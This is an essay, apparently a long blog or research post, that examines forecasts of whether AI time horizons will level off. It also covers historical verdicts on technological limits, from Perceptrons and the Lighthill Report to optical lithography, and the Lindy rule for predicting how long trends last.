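Separately, they fitted one logistic curve to the 15 time horizons, with no components. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so under this fit time horizons could at most double from there. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. The curve's ceiling must therefore be near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

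### Why a good fit proved little

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's estimates. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
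| Two components, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The model in the last row, with two exponential components, becomes METR's single exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well, but its typical error is three times as large. The ranking must therefore depend on how each curve was fitted as well as on its shape. The single logistic curve was fitted to minimise exactly the error in this table, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, and the two-component models are fitted to match success rates on tasks.

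Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also note that all the errors are in-sample, meaning each curve was tested on the same systems it was fitted to, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They call the multiplicative assumption plausible but say that validating it will take substantial work. They say they aimed to show that levelling off is a credible alternative, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible too.

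METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its data because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, suppose two logistic curves are both at 10 minutes and growing at almost the same rate, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes and the other a ceiling of 100,000. After enough time for an exponential to double three times, they are at 75 and 80 minutes. METR's interval for o3 ran from 48 to 165 minutes, which is too wide to distinguish the two curves. After seven doublings, they are at about 560 and 1,260 minutes.

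### How the forecasts did

The single curve failed within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even the bottom of that interval is above the curve's ceiling. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

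Some of the gap arises because METR changed its test in the meantime. Ge and colleagues used results from a set of 170 tasks, but in January 2026 METR moved to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% would put it at about 310 minutes, just inside Opus 4.6's interval, though the estimate for Mythos Preview would still be about three times as high.

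The size of that excess is unreliable. David Rein, a researcher at METR, wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it warns against trusting measurements above 16 hours.

On the old tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, again above the ceiling, though the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR added this result to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, and including it would have raised their ceiling.

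In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made fun of the forecast in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He gave it first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of official forecasts that had repeatedly predicted a slowdown in solar power. He accepts that every exponential ends, but says it needn't end when someone analyses it. He thinks anyone who predicts that AI progress will level off should either model what drives it or, if they treat the causes as unknown, use the Lindy rule and assume that the trend will last about as long again as it already has.

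Alexander refers to the failed line as the team's "original" curve, without saying which of their curves he means. His criticism is right about the single logistic curve but doesn't refute the two-component model, which predicted no departure from METR's trend until July 2026, after both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had appeared. The two-component model also partly meets his demand for an explanation, since it includes an account of what was driving progress and why it might stop. But its dates come from the shape of past data, not from anything known about the limits of reasoning training.

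The two-component model's forecasts have nonetheless been too low. The model followed METR's older trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, so at that rate the leading system would have reached about five hours by the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

Developments after July are a better test. In November, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human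 Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

A working week is far above what the two-component model allows. On 6 June 2026, when reasoning ability was supposed to be halfway to its ceiling, METR's old trend was at roughly six hours. The reasoning factor could at most double after that, so the model's ceiling is around 12 hours, or somewhat more if base ability was still growing. The reports of METR's update are second-hand and the tasks have changed again, but it is hard to explain a threefold gap by those two problems.

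Ge and colleagues could refit the same model with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. Doing this once would be reasonable, because the idea of a base component and a reasoning component in AI doesn't depend on any particular date. But if every new system required another revision, the model would no longer predict anything.

### A test on later systems

In its April 2026 study of whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI tested curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest results on each of four measures, starting with as few as four or five data points, and used each curve to predict the later results. It then added the next result to the fitted data and repeated the process until it ran out of data. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data ended.

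The slowest of the eight was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics tests. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

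On the fourth measure, the WeirdML V2 coding tests, one straight line for all models predicted best. Epoch AI suggests developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tests like these, which allow a model five attempts and no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

These results support Ge and colleagues' decision to give reasoning a separate curve, but they are much weaker evidence on whether that curve is levelling off. None of Epoch AI's eight candidates had a ceiling, so a slowdown could have shown up only as a less steep second line in one of the two that allowed a change of slope.

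Epoch AI warns that the division between reasoning models and the rest isn't clean. Over the same few months, developers also increased reinforcement learning and began to use much more computation when a model answers a question. Any of these could have caused the acceleration. Several curves that speed up continuously also fit individual measures well, and extending one of them would give a very different forecast from extending a straight line.

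Some of the acceleration in time horizons may come from how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

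The leading systems crossed most of that flat stretch in going from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to o1, which Lee puts at 40. Reasoning training arrived at the same time, so METR's chart may overstate its effect. The flat stretch can't fully explain the acceleration, because the mathematics index also accelerated and doesn't use human time. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and got a chart almost identical to METR's. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could have other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks, which is a reason for caution about METR's November figures.

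The Epoch Capabilities Index hasn't slowed either. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year after August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions may not be comparable, so the higher figure isn't good evidence of a speed-up, but these figures don't support an inflection point in 2025.

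### How much further can reasoning training go?

A better reason to expect reasoning to level off is its cost. In the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates two ways of spending more on reasoning. A company can do more reinforcement learning (RL) during training, which teaches the model to reason better, or it can let the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it. Researchers call the second inference compute.

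In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more inference compute. He finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically requires 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, the roughly tenfold increase in reasoning training between o1 and o3 improved performance only about as much as tripling inference compute would have.

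Companies could make such inefficient increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on a model's initial training and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 roughly doubles the total, from 101 units to 200. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to 10,100, about 50 times as much. Ord concludes that increases on this scale will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from reasoning will have to come from inference.

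In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* used a similar argument to forecast a slowdown. It said that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. Faisal's figure of a doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year. If it is right, the slowdown had not started by November 2026, though the forecast allows for it to start in 2027.

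Depending on inference is worse than depending on training because a company trains a model once and can spread the expense over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts this and agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but argues that the cost of any given ability falls fast. A task that is too expensive for most customers when a model first manages it may be cheap soon afterwards, so the burden falls mainly on the newest and hardest tasks.

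Spending on inference is rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That was 62% more than in September. Twelve more months of growth at that rate would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day. Unless prices fall very quickly, growth in spending will have to slow long before then.

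Reinforcement learning also needs results that can be scored, so it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that METR's update included some tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

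AI also does less well on real work than time horizons suggest. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasters who extend METR's trend badly overestimate how long a task AI can handle in practice, and that the overestimate is growing.

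OpenAI's figures support Naam's claim about the level of the time horizon more strongly than his claim about how fast it is growing. A rough line through the two success rates for each month puts the 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Two hours is a small fraction of a working week, but the increase amounts to a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Naam bases his claim about speed on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and only on June to October. OpenAI's employees may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

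AI systems that do AI research may be the next component. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, also from November 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

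Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He says Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump is like one more component, which will level off in turn, whereas a lasting increase in speed would mean new components were arriving faster. Outsiders can't yet check METR's reasoning on this point because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report.

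## Earlier verdicts that a technology had reached its limit

Nobody knows yet how far reasoning training can go, but people have declared that many other technologies had reached their limits, and some of those judgements are old enough to check. To check one, we need to know which technology the critics examined, what else people applied the result to, and what happened afterwards.

### Perceptrons

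The most famous verdict against neural networks is the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the kind of perceptron they studied, a grid of input units called the retina registers an image. Each association unit receives signals from a few points on the retina through fixed connections. An output unit multiplies each association unit's signal by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and produces a "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University, who invented the perceptron, built one with 400 input units, 512 association units and 8 outputs.

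A small example shows what such a device can't do. Suppose an output unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, this requires

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights work, so training can't find any. But the network can solve the problem if it has one more unit in the middle that switches on only when both inputs are on. With weights of 1 for each input and −2 for the middle unit, and a threshold of 0.5, the output is right in all four cases.

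Minsky and Papert proved similar results for whole images. To tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, its association units need more connections as the retina grows, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points each unit needs many hundreds. An ordinary computer could do both with a simple program.

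These proofs are correct, but they apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights whose association units each take input from a small part of the image. Minsky and Papert had no proof about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called testing that judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might find a good way to train such networks.

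*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) uses interviews and documents to trace how this became a verdict on neural networks in general. Neural network researchers already knew the limits of one-layer networks and saw them as a reason to study larger ones. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people can't tell at a glance either whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks at Stanford, told Olazaran that the proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group was using.

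By 1969, however, few people were left to make that case. Widrow had moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for neural networks in 1966 and switched to a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, but his main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically had only $40,000 or $50,000 to give. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend millions, but it backed symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Olazaran later argued that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution produced the "official interpretation" of the debate, that researchers had to abandon neural networks.

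Olazaran probably understates how strong the critics' case was. He starts from the sociological principle that a controversy decides which side is technically superior, so superiority can't explain who won. Yet by his own account, researchers had tried for years to train networks with several layers without finding an adequate method. A funder in 1969 had good reason to doubt that they would succeed soon, but no proof that they never would.

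Two decades later, in *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) accepted that *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, showed "something much less" than the death of neural networks, and that it misleadingly suggested one-layer networks were the heart of the subject. He admits to some hostility, and to having thought that neural networks were wasting research money. But for how the book was read, he mainly blames AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence. He argues that because they wanted to know whether neural networks were good or bad, they were bound to read a study of what one kind could do as a judgement on all of them. He and Minsky had wanted to ask which tasks the networks were good for.

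By then researchers were using backpropagation to train networks with several layers. Papert describes a small one that learned the two-input problem above after 2,232 training cycles. He was unimpressed, and still thought that attempts to put neural networks to practical use were misguided. This second verdict proved less accurate than the first, because it covered the kind of network that later succeeded.

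### Lighthill's three categories

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council had to decide which AI projects to fund. It asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. Lighthill agreed on the understanding that he would describe how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with a reply by the psychologist N. S. Sutherland and comments by three other scientists in the volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

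Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was work on general-purpose robots. The B stood for both "building robots" and "bridge", because this work was supposed to connect the other two categories. Lighthill argued that AI was a single field only if the work did connect them, and he thought it didn't.

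Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among 10 actions at each step, there are a million possible sequences of 6 steps and a trillion of 12. A general search method soon takes too long unless programmers give it detailed knowledge of the problem. According to an encyclopedia article on the *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, category C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B.

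John McCarthy, who had named AI and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, rejected Lighthill's categories. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he argues that they leave out the field's main scientific work, the study of problem-solving itself, regardless of its applications or whether brains solve problems the same way. He also points out that Lighthill names many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy saw problems with AI research, but he thought it had a subject of its own that could still be studied if a particular robot failed.

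Lighthill and McCarthy could therefore agree that the robots were disappointing and still disagree about what to fund. Lighthill saw AI as automation and brain science, plus work that had failed to connect them, so funders could support the two fields separately. McCarthy thought there was a general science of problem-solving, in which case cutting the connecting work would remove something the other two fields may later depend on.

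Lighthill's forecast was partly right. Character recognition became ordinary engineering, but researchers never abandoned general-purpose robots. His argument about the combinatorial explosion was sound for the search methods of the time, but like the proofs about perceptrons, it left open whether a program could learn the knowledge that programmers would otherwise have to supply.

Lighthill had judged the parts of AI separately and approved of some of the work, but the British government used his report as a basis for ending support for AI research at most universities. Olazaran also connects the report to cuts in robotics funding in the 1970s, including those that affected Shakey. In the United States, though, growth in science funding had already been slowing since about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance.

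### The long life of optical lithography

Chipmakers use a machine called an aligner to shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The pattern guides the next stage of manufacturing, and smaller patterns make faster chips. In the late 1970s, experts were confident that visible and ultraviolet light would soon reach their limit, and that X-rays or electron beams would take over.

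The economist Rebecca Henderson studied why this didn't happen. For Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, she drew on interviews with more than 100 people and data on every commercial aligner project from 1962 to 1986. The experts had started from a standard formula in optics,

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on things like the quality of the lens and the coating. They thought it would be hard to use wavelengths below about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). With k₁ at 1 and NA at 0.167, the smallest possible feature was 0.24/0.167, or about 1.44 microns.

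The figure of 0.167 came partly from what customers wanted, not just from the properties of glass. A larger lens gives a sharper image but a smaller depth of focus, which is how far the wafer can be from the ideal position before the image blurs. Depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Chipmakers at the time wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, or 3 × k₁ × wavelength / NA. Setting the two expressions equal cancels the wavelength and, with k₁ at 1, gives NA = 0.5/3, or 0.167.

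Chipmakers then learned to position wafers more precisely, until they needed a depth of focus only about equal to the feature size. The same calculation now allowed an NA of 0.5. Nikon and Canon entered the industry and found ways to make much larger lenses of the required quality. Better coatings and process control also reduced k₁.

| What changed | Value assumed around 1978 | Later value | Calculated limit after this change, in microns |
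|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| k₁ in factories | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| k₁ in research settings | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Every row uses the same wavelength, and the last two rows include the larger lens. The experts' formula was right, but they wrongly assumed that the lenses, coatings and customers of 1978 were as fixed as the wavelength of light. Henderson argues that years of small improvements had made these conditions so familiar to engineers that they no longer noticed they were making an assumption.

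Meanwhile the alternatives had to produce ever finer features to compete. The designers of the first X-ray aligners had aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray aligner had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The electrical engineer Fabian Pease notes that researchers had used electron beams to draw lines under 0.1 microns wide as early as 1960, and lines of 0.01 microns three years later. But a narrow electron beam is slow, as the trade site SemiWiki explains, and a factory has to process a great many wafers.

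Experts kept predicting new limits for optical lithography. When Henderson wrote, they put the limit at around 0.2 microns, and at the current rate of progress chipmakers would need a replacement within three or four years. Resor, writing in the trade press, describes a later industry plan under which optical lithography would become obsolete before features reached 0.1 microns, and says that the plan "didn't last long". According to SemiWiki, chipmakers eventually used optical methods for the 14-nanometre (0.014-micron) generation of chips, though by then such names no longer gave the size of any particular feature. Around 2019, about four decades after the first predictions that optical lithography was nearly finished, chipmakers began mass production with its successor, which uses extreme ultraviolet light of a much shorter wavelength.

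Clayton Christensen found something similar in his 1992 study of disk drives, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. In Henderson's account of his work, individual components often improved dramatically past the point where firms expected them to level off, and the technology was too complex to forecast accurately. Christensen also noticed that a firm's prediction could be self-fulfilling. Once managers believed a component was near its limit, they moved money to its replacement, and the old component stopped improving at that firm.

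When a component levels off, it is hard to tell whether it reached a physical limit or its engineers moved on to other work. One way to tell is to compare firms that chose to focus on different components. If a component stalls at one firm but keeps improving at another, a physical limit can't have caused the stall at the first.

### A record that has stood since 1976

So far the critics have mostly been too pessimistic, but sometimes progress does stop. On 28 July 1976, a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, set the official air speed record for a crewed jet at about 3,530 km/h, and nobody has broken it since.

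Astral Codex Ten uses the record as an example of three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limit and gave way to a better one, up to the ramjet. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to squeeze the incoming air, so it can't take off from a standstill. The SR-71's Pratt & Whitney J58 engines were turbojets with compressors, not pure ramjets. At high speed, ducts carried some of the air around the core of the engine to the afterburner, where it burned much as it would in a ramjet.

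The record has lasted even though faster flight is physically possible and engineers knew how to achieve it. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber, carried a pilot at more than twice the SR-71's speed. It doesn't count for the jet record, but its own record for a crewed, powered aircraft has stood even longer. In 2004 an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine, the X-43A, briefly flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody had enough reason to pay for faster aircraft. The SR-71's customer wanted photographs of other countries, and getting them no longer depended on faster aircraft because satellites could do much of the work.

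Passenger aircraft got slower. Concorde began carrying passengers at about twice the speed of sound in 1976 and retired in 2003, and no airline has flown a supersonic service since. Someone with a chart of aircraft speeds in 1970 could have correctly said that each engine so far had been followed by a new one, but could not have told from the chart whether anyone would buy the next one.

### Did the AI winters slow AI?

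The AI winters were periods when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed. People usually date one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 until some time in the 1990s. If progress paused too, charts of what AI could do should be flat for those years.

The AI winters are hard to find in the history of computer chess. Lighthill had considered chess programs no better than human amateurs. In 1978, in the middle of the first winter, a program from Northwestern University won a game against the international master David Levy, although Levy won the match. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and its successor, Deep Blue, defeated Kasparov in 1997. That was the 24th year of Lighthill's 25-year forecast and, by most accounts, during or just after the second winter.

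But chess was unusually well protected from funding cuts. Chess programs improved largely by searching more positions on faster computers, which the computer industry had many other reasons to build. IBM paid for Deep Blue, and hobbyists and makers of chess computers kept working. The areas that lost the most support, such as robots with general abilities, have no comparable series of scores going back to the 1970s. The chess results therefore show that some parts of AI can keep advancing when funding collapses, but they don't show that the winters did little harm.

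Neural networks had their own winter, and the harm that a loss of interest can do is easier to see there. About 17 years passed between *Perceptrons* and the work that popularized backpropagation in 1986. We can't say how much of that delay came from the book and how much from the difficulty of the problem or slow computers.

### Two opposite mistakes

Critics of neural networks and optical lithography mistook the limit of one part for the limit of the whole technology. Their calculations were correct, but the one in *Perceptrons* applied to a single layer of adjustable weights, and the one in lithography applied to a lens of a certain size, which experts had come to regard as a property of the technology.

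People who know these stories can easily make the opposite mistake of assuming that a successor will arrive because one always has before. The air speed record is the clearest counterexample. The companies that invested in X-ray lithography made both mistakes, underestimating the old technology and overestimating how soon the new one would be ready.

The delay before a successor arrives also matters. Networks with several layers took roughly 17 years to overcome the limits of the perceptron, and extreme ultraviolet light took roughly 40 years to replace older optical methods. A prediction in 1969 that neural networks would achieve little in the next decade would have been right. When successors take this long, stacked S-curves may not add up to a smooth trend.

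One can check a claimed limit, for language models or anything else, by listing everything the argument holds fixed and asking whether anybody is working to change it. In 1978 that list would have included the lenses and the customers' demand for a large depth of focus. For an expected successor, one can ask what it is, who will pay for it, and what it still can't do. Electron beams had excellent resolution in 1960, but they were too slow for a factory.

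### How often are such verdicts right?

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), by the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, tested on a broader sample the usual view that a new technology's performance follows a single S-curve, which starts below the old technology's, crosses it once, and ends above it. Sood and Tellis tracked the performance of 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. For each technology they plotted a measure such as a printer's dots per inch over time, then examined the shape of the curve and where it crossed the curves of rival technologies.

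The results contradicted the single S-curve. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. Some old technologies regained the lead after a rival had overtaken them, and in other cases the lead never changed. If this pattern is common, a few years without improvement are weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, and a company that abandons it then may miss the next jump.

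Some of those steps may come from the way Sood and Tellis measured performance. The chart for the best printer on sale stays flat until somebody launches a better one, even if engineers are making steady progress in the laboratory. The sample also covers only computing and electronics technologies that got far enough to have a performance record, so it is little help in estimating how often promising ideas fail before they reach the market.

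Still, they chose technologies by market, which is better than choosing them for a good story. Henderson picked optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long. Her other examples are memorable for the same reason. They include home iceboxes, which improved when electric refrigerators appeared, and gas lamps, which improved in competition with Edison's electric ones. People remember *Perceptrons* partly because neural networks became successful again later.

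Correct verdicts attract less attention. Henderson mentions the historian Edward Constant's account of aerospace engineers who used basic physics to predict the limits of the piston engine, which the jet engine then replaced in fast aircraft. Henderson also accepts that the usual cycle of growth and exhaustion describes many industries well in hindsight, including cement and sailing ships.

A handful of cases like these can show how a verdict goes wrong, but not how often. To measure that, someone would have to collect predictions of technological limits, including the ones people have forgotten because they came true.

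## How the choice of unit changes the numbers in a forecast

Since nobody has a record of how often judgments about technological limits turn out to be right, forecasters tend to use simpler methods. They may look at how long a technology has lasted, multiply the probabilities of the developments it still needs, or extend a trend. Each method requires them to decide what to count, and that choice can change the forecast a great deal even when everyone agrees on the facts.

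### Forecasting from age

The Lindy rule needs only the age of the thing in question. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t/(T + t)

When t = T, this is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. When t = T/3, it is one quarter. The mean is infinite because the rule gives extremely long lives enough probability to make it so, which leaves only the median and other percentiles as useful summaries.

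The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott defended the rule by arguing that we usually come across things at an ordinary moment in their lives, so we are as likely to see them in the first half as in the second. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives another argument. Suppose a technology has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low, so we should expect it to last longer, even though the technology hasn't become any sturdier.

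In May 2026, Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in the Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. His family tree of methods runs from neural networks (1950s) through multilayer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010), transformers (2017) and chatbots (2022) to reasoning (2024). He calculated the expected wait for another advance as big as transformers and for one as big as deep learning. The table adds the youngest and oldest methods on the tree.

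| What the forecaster counts | Age in 2026 | 25th percentile | Median | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformers | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Neural networks | About 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 7% |

Alexander concludes that even if AGI needs an advance as big as transformers or deep learning, there is a 25% chance of getting one within three to five years. People who think language models will be enough expect AGI in about the same time.

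He thinks the real wait will probably be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI may soon help them. He also expects companies to exploit a new method quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building bigger models, and they now have the computers for that. This assumes that the new method suits those computers. If it doesn't, companies may have to wait for different chips.

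### Sooner to end, sooner to be replaced

Counting reasoning models as a separate technology gives a median of two years, which can be used to argue that today's AI is nearly finished. But the same rule also puts the next advance of that size about two years away. A dead-end claim depends on the gap between the old method stalling and the new one arriving.

We can estimate the gap by supposing that both times follow the Lindy rule and are independent. The old method then stalls first half the time, whatever its age. The chance that this leaves a gap of more than g times its age is

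1/g − ln(1 + g)/g²

This puts the chance of a gap of more than five years at 20% if we count reasoning models, 37% if we count transformers and 42% if we count deep learning. A finer count makes a long gap less likely at any one handover, but it also means more handovers on the way to a distant goal, and any of them could be late. Overall, a finer count could either strengthen or weaken the claim that AI is at a dead end.

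The two times probably aren't independent. Alexander argues that companies won't risk a new method while extra computation still improves the old one. Once it stops helping, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have. The 17 years between *Perceptrons* and the popular success of backpropagation show that a gap can be much longer, although very few people were looking for a successor then.

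Alexander also uses the rule to predict how long the overall trend will last. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he dates the era of ever-larger models from 2019, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The trend is then seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two more years. The chance is 50% if the trend began with reasoning models in 2024, and 11% if it began with deep learning in 2010.

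### When age is a poor guide

The question "How do you define the thing?" is a serious problem for AI, because every row of the table above is precise and the medians still run from 2 to 70 years. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* instead lists it among several shallow criticisms of the rule, which a forecaster can deal with by making the prediction more precise.

The rule may also suit some levels of the family tree better than others. Ord shows that it can hold for a mixed group without holding for each type within it, though the writer Nassim Taleb claimed that it applies to each type of car as well as to cars in general. If someone picks a radioactive isotope without saying which, the longer an atom of it survives, the longer we should expect it to keep surviving. But once we know which isotope it is, the atom's age doesn't change how much longer we should expect it to last. The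 rule could similarly work for AI methods as a mixed group and fail for transformers.

The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that about half of things picked without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives. But this doesn't mean that a particular thing of known age has an even chance of reaching twice that age. To make the point, he collected the ages of 24 dogs in 1999 and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its 1999 age, and he gave Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

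Caves concludes that the rule is the best available only when we can't identify any relevant time scale. We obviously can for dogs, and for AI we know roughly how long it takes to build a data centre and how fast companies can increase their spending before they run out of money. From this we can learn something about how long the present rate of growth can last, but not when someone will invent a successor to the transformer.

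The Lindy rule doesn't use the intervals between advances in Alexander's own tree. Networks with several layers came 43 years before modern deep learning, which came only 7 years before the transformer. Someone who took the longer interval as typical would expect the next advance as big as deep learning in 2053, while someone who took the shorter one would think it was overdue. Ord says that once we know how long similar things have lasted, we should change the estimate, and it will generally no longer follow the Lindy rule.

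The rule also gives surprisingly high odds to very long futures. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves's earlier paper, calculated this for the scientific journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. By Gott's rule, the journal had a 1 in 20 chance of publishing for more than another 2,337 years. Neural networks would have the same chance of lasting more than another 1,330 years.

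### Six problems, or one?

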